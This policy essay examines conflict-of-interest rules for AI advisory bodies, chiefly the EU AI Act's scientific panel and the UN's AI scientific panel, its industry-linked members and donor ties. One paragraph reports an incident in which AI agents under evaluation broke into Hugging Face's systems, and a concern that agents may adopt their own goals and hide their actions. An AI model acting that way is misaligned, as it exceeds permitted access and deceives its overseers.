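Committees have more reason to go beyond disclosure, because their members help make decisions, whereas someone writing an article can only try to persuade readers. American judges must withdraw from a case if someone might reasonably question their impartiality. Lawyers' clients can consent to some conflicts of interest but not others. One lawyer may represent two brothers buying a restaurant together if both give informed consent, but may not represent two companies competing for the same broadcasting licence, even if both consent.

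A committee on AI rules could make a similar distinction. If a rule would require forty firms to keep the same records, a member who works for one of them could declare the tie and stay in the room. A member should leave the room if a new threshold would exempt only their employer.

Recusal stops working when nearly every decision affects nearly every member. Companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the known members of JTC 21. Those members might have to sit out so many clauses that they would in effect be excluded, leaving the rest to write most of the standard.

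When the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, assesses whether a substance causes cancer, it can invite specialists who have important expertise and a conflict of interest. They attend and answer questions, but they don't draft the sections that interpret the evidence on cancer or take part in the final judgement. This retains more of their knowledge than excluding them would. An AI body could similarly ask company engineers how a test works and let others decide whether to require it.

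The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a comparable split for the UN, in which an expert committee would write the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. Footnotes let readers see who wanted what, unlike members' edits to the main text.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU chose exclusion for the scientific panel that advises its AI Office on general-purpose models. The panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each member must also make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must prevent and manage potential conflicts. Rules the Commission adopted in March 2025 allow up to 60 members.

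A current employee of OpenAI or Google clearly can't serve on the independent scientific panel, but Article 68 doesn't specify whether a professor with a Google grant or someone who left OpenAI two years ago can. In September 2024, before the Commission chose any members, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked it to examine every candidate carefully. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that companies have invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly, and that the only remedy is to avoid conflicts of interest on the panel altogether.

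The number of experts left after exclusion depends on what counts as a conflict. Among the 33 AI ethics researchers whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace, a rule against anyone who had ever received a grant or award from a large technology firm would have left 14. A rule that also counted past jobs and graduate funding would have left one. European academics may have fewer ties, but it would be hard to fill a panel of 60 with people who had never had any. A time-limited rule would be more practical, such as excluding anyone who has received money from a provider in the past three years or now holds shares in one.

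The EU can be strict about who joins the panel because the Act gives the Commission another way to get information about companies' models. The Commission can demand documents from a provider of general-purpose models, evaluate the model, and appoint panel members to do the evaluation, so the experts don't depend on the company to volunteer information.

### The dispute over the UN's panel

The UN did not exclude company staff from its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The members announced in February 2026 included Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). The UN's own list, *Panel Members*, states that some members come from the private sector.

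Concerns about conflicts of interest extended beyond company ties. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a briefing, a UN official had told reporters that the panel would work with private laboratories under safeguards against conflicts of interest, as its founding resolution required.

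The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July without declarations of its members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Other international bodies ask for more. The European Medicines Agency puts members' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee that reviews them in confidence.

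Tucker and colleagues worried about the panel's evidence as well as its members. The panel's report warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do. It also concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. A declaration of interests wouldn't reveal either problem, so the panel would have to explain how it chose its subjects and weighed its sources. Tucker and colleagues followed their own recommendation by disclosing that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that first proposed the panel.

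On 21 September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The brief's more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The UN described the panel's members as independent experts.

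Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

Ties of this sort are looser than a job or a shareholding. A donor might give money both to an AI company and to a research institute where a panel member works. The member could then hesitate to criticise the company, or could be more willing to warn about AI because the donor cares about its dangers. The brief criticises OpenAI, so leniency seems unlikely here, but it could still be slanted towards the donors' favourite subjects. The usual forms would also help little, because a member could comply by declaring the institute's grant, and the reader would still have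 to discover that the same donor had financed OpenAI. An acknowledgement by the UN helps that reader only if it identifies the members and donors concerned, and the notice on "A Path" fell short of this.

The two company employees are a simpler case. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and Google is a rival, so a harsh brief could have hurt one employer and helped the other. Nothing suggests that either member slanted the text. A recusal rule would have kept both out of the drafting without anyone having to ask, and the panel could still have asked them technical questions.

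Tucker and colleagues had proposed such a rule in July, along with a standing committee on conflicts, published declarations and pooled funding that nobody could tie to a particular report. Someone would first have to decide who has the authority to impose the rule. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the governments that founded the AI panel couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that didn't specify how to make the panel's rules of procedure.
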